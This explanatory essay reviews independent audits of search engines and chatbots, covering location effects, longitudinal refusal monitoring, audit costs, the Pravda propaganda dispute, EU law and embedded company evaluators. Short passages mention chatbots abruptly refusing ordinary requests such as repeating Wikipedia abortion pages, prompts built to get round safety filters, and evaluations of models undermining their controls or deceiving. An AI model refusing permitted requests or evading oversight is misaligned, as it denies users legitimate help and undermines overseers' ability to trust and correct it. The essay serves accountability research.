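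On Google, 90% of the news sites were the same for searches from Ohio and California, compared with 77% on DuckDuckGo and 57% on Bing. Between these states and London, the overlap fell to 61–65% on Google and below 45% on the other two. Some of this difference is harmless, since a reader in London may well want British newspapers.

The content also differed by location. Among DuckDuckGo's articles that focused on the conspiracy theory, almost 40% in California supported it or left it unchecked, compared with 30% in Ohio and 25% in London. Bing returned more than twice as many supportive articles in Ohio as in California, while Google's mix was stable across locations. These differences follow no obvious political pattern, so an auditor cannot correct for location by assuming that conservative places get more conspiracy theories.

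The search engine still mattered more than the location. In any one location, Google shared at most a fifth of its news sites with either competitor.

An auditor can place agents only where there are servers to rent. Both this audit and the earlier one on conspiracy theories used Ohio, then a swing state, because Amazon had no servers in a solidly Republican state. A proxy, like the one in AI Forensics' system, widens the choice of locations. All these location effects were measured in a few places with data centres, and results elsewhere could differ by more.

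### When to audit again

Most of the Bern team's work on change over time consists of repeated audits, which ask the same products the same questions at a later date. These audits can show that something changed, but not when or how often. With only two dates, a steady decline looks the same as a brief dip on the second date.

Auditors could instead test a product whenever the company releases a new model. The switch from Bard to Gemini suggests this would catch some of the largest changes, and it would cost far less than continuous testing. But it depends on the company announcing what it changes, and the model is only part of the product. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that the dated snapshots providers offer of their closed models do not freeze the safety systems around them.

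Continuous monitoring does not depend on announcements. The Bern team came closest to it around the 2020 US election, in a run that Ulloa, Makhortykh and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Novelty in news search*. Agents in Oregon and Frankfurt kept searching the news from the morning of election day until two days after the media declared Joe Biden the winner. The researchers scored each results list from 0 to 1 by how much of it was new to the agent, giving more weight to higher positions. A new item at the top of a list of 50 adds about 0.09 to the score, and one in tenth place adds about 0.03.

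By the time Biden won, Bing had shown the Oregon agents 3,599 new items for "donald trump" and 1,110 for "joe biden". The authors could not tell whether Bing's ranking caused the imbalance or whether its news sources published more about Trump. Once Pennsylvania's result settled the election, new items about Biden surged on every search engine in the analysis. The surge soon faded, and new items about Trump again outnumbered those about Biden on Bing. The authors write that "scattered snapshots might miss the big picture". A researcher who had searched only during the surge, for example, would have got the imbalance backwards.

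The run also shows how monitoring for longer than planned can weaken an audit's controls. The team started with 240 agents, four for every combination of conditions, so that it could account for random variation. For comparison, it also ran six searches unrelated to the US election, such as "holocaust" and "virtual reality". When the vote count dragged on, the team had to save money, so it dropped the comparison searches and kept only one agent per condition. It thereby lost its best means of telling real change from chance.

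### Changes that nobody announced

Metaxa and Engler (2026) make a similar argument about chatbots in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. They want researchers to move beyond both one-off and periodic audits to systems that question language models daily or weekly. They share some of the Bern team's reasons, but add that nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question that it wasn't asked at the time.

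Their main example is AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Metaxa helped to build. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Every two weeks, the system sends 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics to models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, asks each model to repeat each page, and records whether it refuses. In the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

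Two changes that OpenAI had not announced stood out. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. According to Metaxa and Engler, the rate was back to normal a week later. A quarterly audit would have had about a one-in-thirteen chance of falling in that week.

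These percentages come from very few pages. The 20% for abortion was two pages, each sent only once. GPT-4.1's abortion refusals also rose, so Dai and colleagues sent it several pages 100 more times each. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds.

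In the reruns, GPT-4.1 refused abortion pages often and consistently. But nobody had sent it the same pages 100 times a month earlier, so the 75 refusals could be a new development or something that single tries had missed. The authors conclude that refusals "likely" increased, which seems fair. To separate change from chance, an auditor has to ask each question repeatedly in every round, including the uneventful ones.

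Metaxa and Engler say that such data cannot prove that company policy or news events caused a change. With 52 categories and several models, some jumps will coincide with headlines by chance. It is also unclear how many people the Israel change affected. GPT-5 had come out on 7 August and showed no such rise, so many ChatGPT users may never have encountered the change. Few people ask a chatbot to recite a Wikipedia article, so a refusal to do so is only weak evidence of how it answers ordinary questions.

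Some products need closer watching than others. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 switched between answering and refusing on 173 pages, while DeepSeek did so on seven in English and three in Chinese.

### What it would cost

Ulloa and colleagues report that 360 agents gathered about 812 megabytes every seven minutes in the Bern team's most complete collection. Running continuously, they would produce roughly 167 gigabytes a day, or 61 terabytes a year. At that rate, the team's five-terabyte server disk would have been full after a month. All 15 of the team's collections from 2020 and 2021 came to about 1.25 terabytes, which the agents would produce in just over a week.

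Storing the pages is probably easier than paying for the machines. An auditor could compress the pages and search for terms like "flat earth" less often than every seven minutes. One search a day by all 360 agents would produce only 0.8 gigabytes. But the agents also need 180 rented machines while they run, and the team has already been short of money twice, leading to the cut during the election and a halving of the number of agents between the two rounds of the conspiracy audit.

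People also have to judge the results. For search engines this gets easier with time, because later rounds often return pages that the coders have already classified. A chatbot writes a new text every time, so the coders have to read a full set of answers in every round. AI Watchman avoids most of this work by searching for set phrases such as "I can't repeat", which works because it measures refusals rather than accuracy.

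Repeating prompts makes monitoring slower and more expensive. Metaxa and Engler estimate that a monitor should send each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. AI Watchman sends each page once per round, and a round already takes about ten days. At that speed, 20 repetitions would take about 200 days, and a change that lasted one week would be over long before they finished. Sending more requests in parallel would take less time but cost more. On a fixed budget, a monitor has to use far fewer different prompts if it is to catch such short changes and distinguish them from chance.

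## Independent audits and company accountability

Makhortykh and colleagues want outsiders to test chatbots because companies disclose too little for anyone to check the products otherwise. For example, *LLMs grooming or data voids* reports finding no public information on the default temperature of Copilot or Grok-2. A company could monitor its own chatbot far more cheaply than a university can, though, because it already holds the conversations, knows when the model changed and doesn't have to get past a CAPTCHA.

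This premise equally supports outside testing and making companies disclose more, and the team asks for both. Even if companies published everything the team wants, outsiders would still have to test a sample to confirm the figures.

### What the team asks of companies

*How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19* (2020) asked search engine companies to provide open infrastructure for comparing their algorithms and suggested letting users opt out of randomised results as well as personalised ones. Few users would look for this option, since few know that chance affects what they see. Auditors might find it more useful. If identical agents still received different results with randomisation off, the cause would have to be something else, such as servers that had not yet updated.

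Makhortykh and his co-authors also asked whether search engines should suspend randomisation in public emergencies, but left the question open. They accepted that randomisation can help people discover new sources, but thought consistent information matters more in a health crisis. Suspending it would give everyone the same ranking, even if that ranking was bad. On Yandex, a fixed ranking could have shown coronavirusleaks.com to all users or to none.

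*Stochastic lies* (2024) calls on companies to disclose how consistent their chatbots' answers are and how they evaluate users' engagement with the chatbots. It also calls on them to give researchers data and assess the risks to society. The data could include aggregated figures on what people ask, like those Google Trends provides for searches. The paper also suggests reducing randomness on sensitive topics such as the war in Ukraine and US elections.

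Reducing randomness could make a chatbot's answers less accurate. Suppose a company removes all randomness, so that its chatbot always gives its more likely answer to a yes-or-no question. If the chatbot used to give the false answer 40% of the time, every user now gets the true one, but if it gave the false answer 60% of the time, every user now gets the false one. In 2023 all three chatbots often departed from the expert baseline on whether the conflict in eastern Ukraine was a civil war, and less randomness might have made those answers worse.

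A chatbot can also be consistent by refusing every time. In AI Watchman's reruns, GPT-4.1 never repeated the Wikipedia page on abortion, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't help the reader. If companies had to publish only a consistency figure, a company could get a perfect score by having its chatbot refuse every question about the war. The figure is useful only alongside the rates of correct answers and refusals.

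The team proposes to reduce randomness through guardrails, the rules and technical controls that limit what a chatbot may say, rather than seek consistency for its own sake. It concedes that guardrails need frequent updates, test questions in many languages and constant monitoring. Less randomness would also help auditors, though the paper does not mention this, because an error that appears every time takes one query to catch, while a rare one can take dozens.

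### Grooming or missing information

Outside auditors can show that a chatbot gives a bad answer, but it is much harder for them to show why. The team ran into this problem in a dispute over the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that mass-translate pro-Kremlin material.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids*, NewsGuard saw this as a sign of "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false claims to get them into a model's training data or the search results it reads. Alyukov, Makhortykh and two co-authors proposed data voids as a different explanation. These are topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot that searches for them finds whatever else has been published.

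They tested the two explanations by auditing ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Copilot and Grok-2 in April 2025. They ran eight instances of each chatbot, in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers to 13 English prompts. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, including one about whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. Three covered well-known claims that major media had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five copied narrow claims that the team had found only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia.

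The researchers reasoned that links to Pravda should appear for all kinds of prompts if grooming had worked, but mainly for obscure ones if data voids were responsible.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims (3 prompts) | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's prompts (5) | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims (5) | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and only four of those cited a Pravda link in support. The other 30 answers that cited Pravda rejected the claim, although ten of them presented it as a matter of "conflicting reports". The authors conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does.

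The 5% and NewsGuard's 33% measure different things. According to the team, NewsGuard counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and did not publish its full prompts or coding rules. The team's set included eight easier or different prompts, and it ran its test a month later. By then the companies may have made changes, and NewsGuard's report may have prompted reliable coverage of some of the claims.

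The pattern in the table fits data voids, but it is weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because repeated answers to the same prompt were nearly identical. On three prompts, for example, all eight Copilot instances cited Pravda. In effect, the study has 13 observations, one for each prompt, and five of the prompts produced Pravda links. If those five had fallen at random among the 13, they would have missed all three well-known claims about one time in five.

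The two explanations also overlap. A propagandist who fills a topic with little coverage with false stories, and gets a chatbot to cite them, has groomed the chatbot by NewsGuard's definition. The authors acknowledge that somebody could target data voids deliberately, but they reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the topic, which does not look like targeting. That is a reasonable argument about Pravda's intentions, but it matters less to users, who get the same link either way.

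Gemini's results are harder to explain because it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet never cited a Pravda site. The claims could have come from its training data or from pages it read but did not list, or it could have made them up. The researchers think invention is unlikely to be the main cause across the chatbots, since they found no made-up web addresses and several chatbots endorsed the same claims, but they cannot rule it out. Google could investigate by checking which pages Gemini retrieved for each answer and rerunning the prompts with search switched off.

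The remedy depends on the cause. A company can counter grooming by removing the network's pages from its training data and blocking its sites in search. Blocking also stops the links in a data void, but the chatbot still has no good source, and the next site it finds may be no better. For data voids, the authors recommend getting reliable reporting onto neglected topics. Search engines would work with news organisations and pass warnings about data voids to the chatbots that use their results.

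An outside audit also cannot show how many people ask such questions. The researchers write that users are unlikely to meet this content under normal conditions, which is plausible for a question about 13 laboratories in Armenia. But they have no data on what users ask, and they call on companies to provide it. They describe the study as preliminary. It covers one day and one language, and the team's earlier work found large differences between languages. Results may also depend on the model version. In a small extra test in Britain, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of answers and Grok-2 in none.

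### What EU law offers

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of the disclosure the team wants. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million active users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including to elections, public debate and health. Independent auditors must check every year whether they comply. Independent researchers also have a right to some of their data.

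Set against these rules, the team's requests have had mixed success:

| What the team asked for | Nearest rule in the Act |
|---|---|
| Open auditing infrastructure (2020) | Researchers' access to data (Article 40), but no shared tools |
| Opt-out from randomised results (2020) | An option without profiling (Article 38), which does not cover chance |
| Figures on how consistent answers are (2024) | No specific rule |
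| Data for researchers (2024) | Article 40 |
| Assessment of risks to society (2024) | Article 34 |
| Less randomness on sensitive topics (2024) | A general duty to reduce risks (Article 35) |

In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) sorted audits by purpose to connect such duties with the methods auditors use. Risk-uncovering studies, often by journalists or users, find previously unknown problems. Reverse engineering studies change one input, such as location, to learn how the system reacts. Interface design studies examine how buttons and layouts steer users, and risk-measuring studies quantify a known risk.

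The Bern team's comparison of Ohio, California and London is largely reverse engineering, and its counts of pages that promote conspiracy theories measure a risk. For both kinds of study, Panigutti and colleagues recommend a baseline that separates systematic behaviour from random fluctuation. The team's identical search agents provide such a baseline, but its chatbot comparison of October 2023 and May 2024 does not, because it asked each question only once per language and date.

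The Act's definitions cover search engines more clearly than chatbots. It defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Google's AI summaries seem to meet this definition because they are part of a search engine. A chatbot that searches the web arguably does too, but one that answers purely from its training does not search anything. In the April 2025 audit, the chatbots themselves determined when to search, so on a literal reading the same product could qualify for one question but not the next. The Act's other main category, the online platform, covers services that store users' content and spread it to the public, which does not describe a private conversation with a chatbot well.

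Where the Act does apply, the yearly auditors can see much more than the Bern team. Panigutti and colleagues note that companies must give auditors meaningful access to algorithms and IT systems, including test environments. But most published methods assume an auditor without internal access, so the yearly auditors have few examples to follow. A yearly inspection could also easily miss something like GPT-5's week of abortion refusals, unless the company kept records and the auditors knew to ask for them.

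### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have recently gone further and let evaluators work inside their organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

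Embedded evaluators can learn things that querying a chatbot cannot reveal. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) mentions watching models during training and following the decisions about how to build and release them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company uses the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because its business is evaluating AI models and it wants this kind of access. But the argument is sound, and it applies even more strongly to the Bern team, which tests only products already on the market.

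In return for this access, the evaluators give up some control over what they publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up AI research at the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, a broader right than the October terms describe. The assessment reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions.

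OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly describe the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,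 promised.

The Bern team audits from outside, so it cannot see training runs or server logs, but no company chose it, and it can publish every prompt and answer without asking permission. It also studies different questions from Apollo and Transluce. The tasks they describe concern how models behave under training, testing and oversight, and do not include checking what a chatbot tells a Russian speaker about the war in Ukraine. Inside access could help answer that question, since an evaluator with the retrieval logs could probably settle much of the dispute over Pravda. But the question would have to be on the evaluator's agenda, which the company helps to set.

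### Whether audits change anything

Even if all of this is right, audits may not make companies accountable. For an audit's findings to change anything, somebody with power over the company has to act on them, and somebody has to check later that the company did what it promised.

The team's own requests partly support this doubt. In 2020 the team asked companies to open their systems to auditors. In October 2025 *LLMs grooming or data voids* still called for more audit access and blamed the lack of it on the imbalance of power between companies and researchers. Five years of published audits had evidently not solved the problem, though the Digital Services Act had meanwhile improved the legal position.

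Evaluators with inside access still depend on the companies they review. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, but one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information they want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives those who hope to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. There are no agreed standards or legislation for such reviews, and Anthropic itself writes that there is no settled way to fund them.

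EU law offers a more promising route. Panigutti and colleagues suggest that the yearly auditors use outside findings to check whether a company's risk assessment covers a known problem and whether its countermeasures work. A study like the one on conspiracy theories in search results could then force a company to respond. Their paper does not show that any outside audit has yet had this effect.

Repeated audits would help with the last step, because they can show whether a fix worked and whether it lasted. The Bern team publishes its questions and baselines so that others can check its work, and it criticised NewsGuard for not doing so. But when an audit is repeated, a company that knows the questions can correct its answers to them without fixing its answers to similar ones. A monitoring project could guard against this by keeping some questions secret while it uses them and publishing them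 once it has replaced them.
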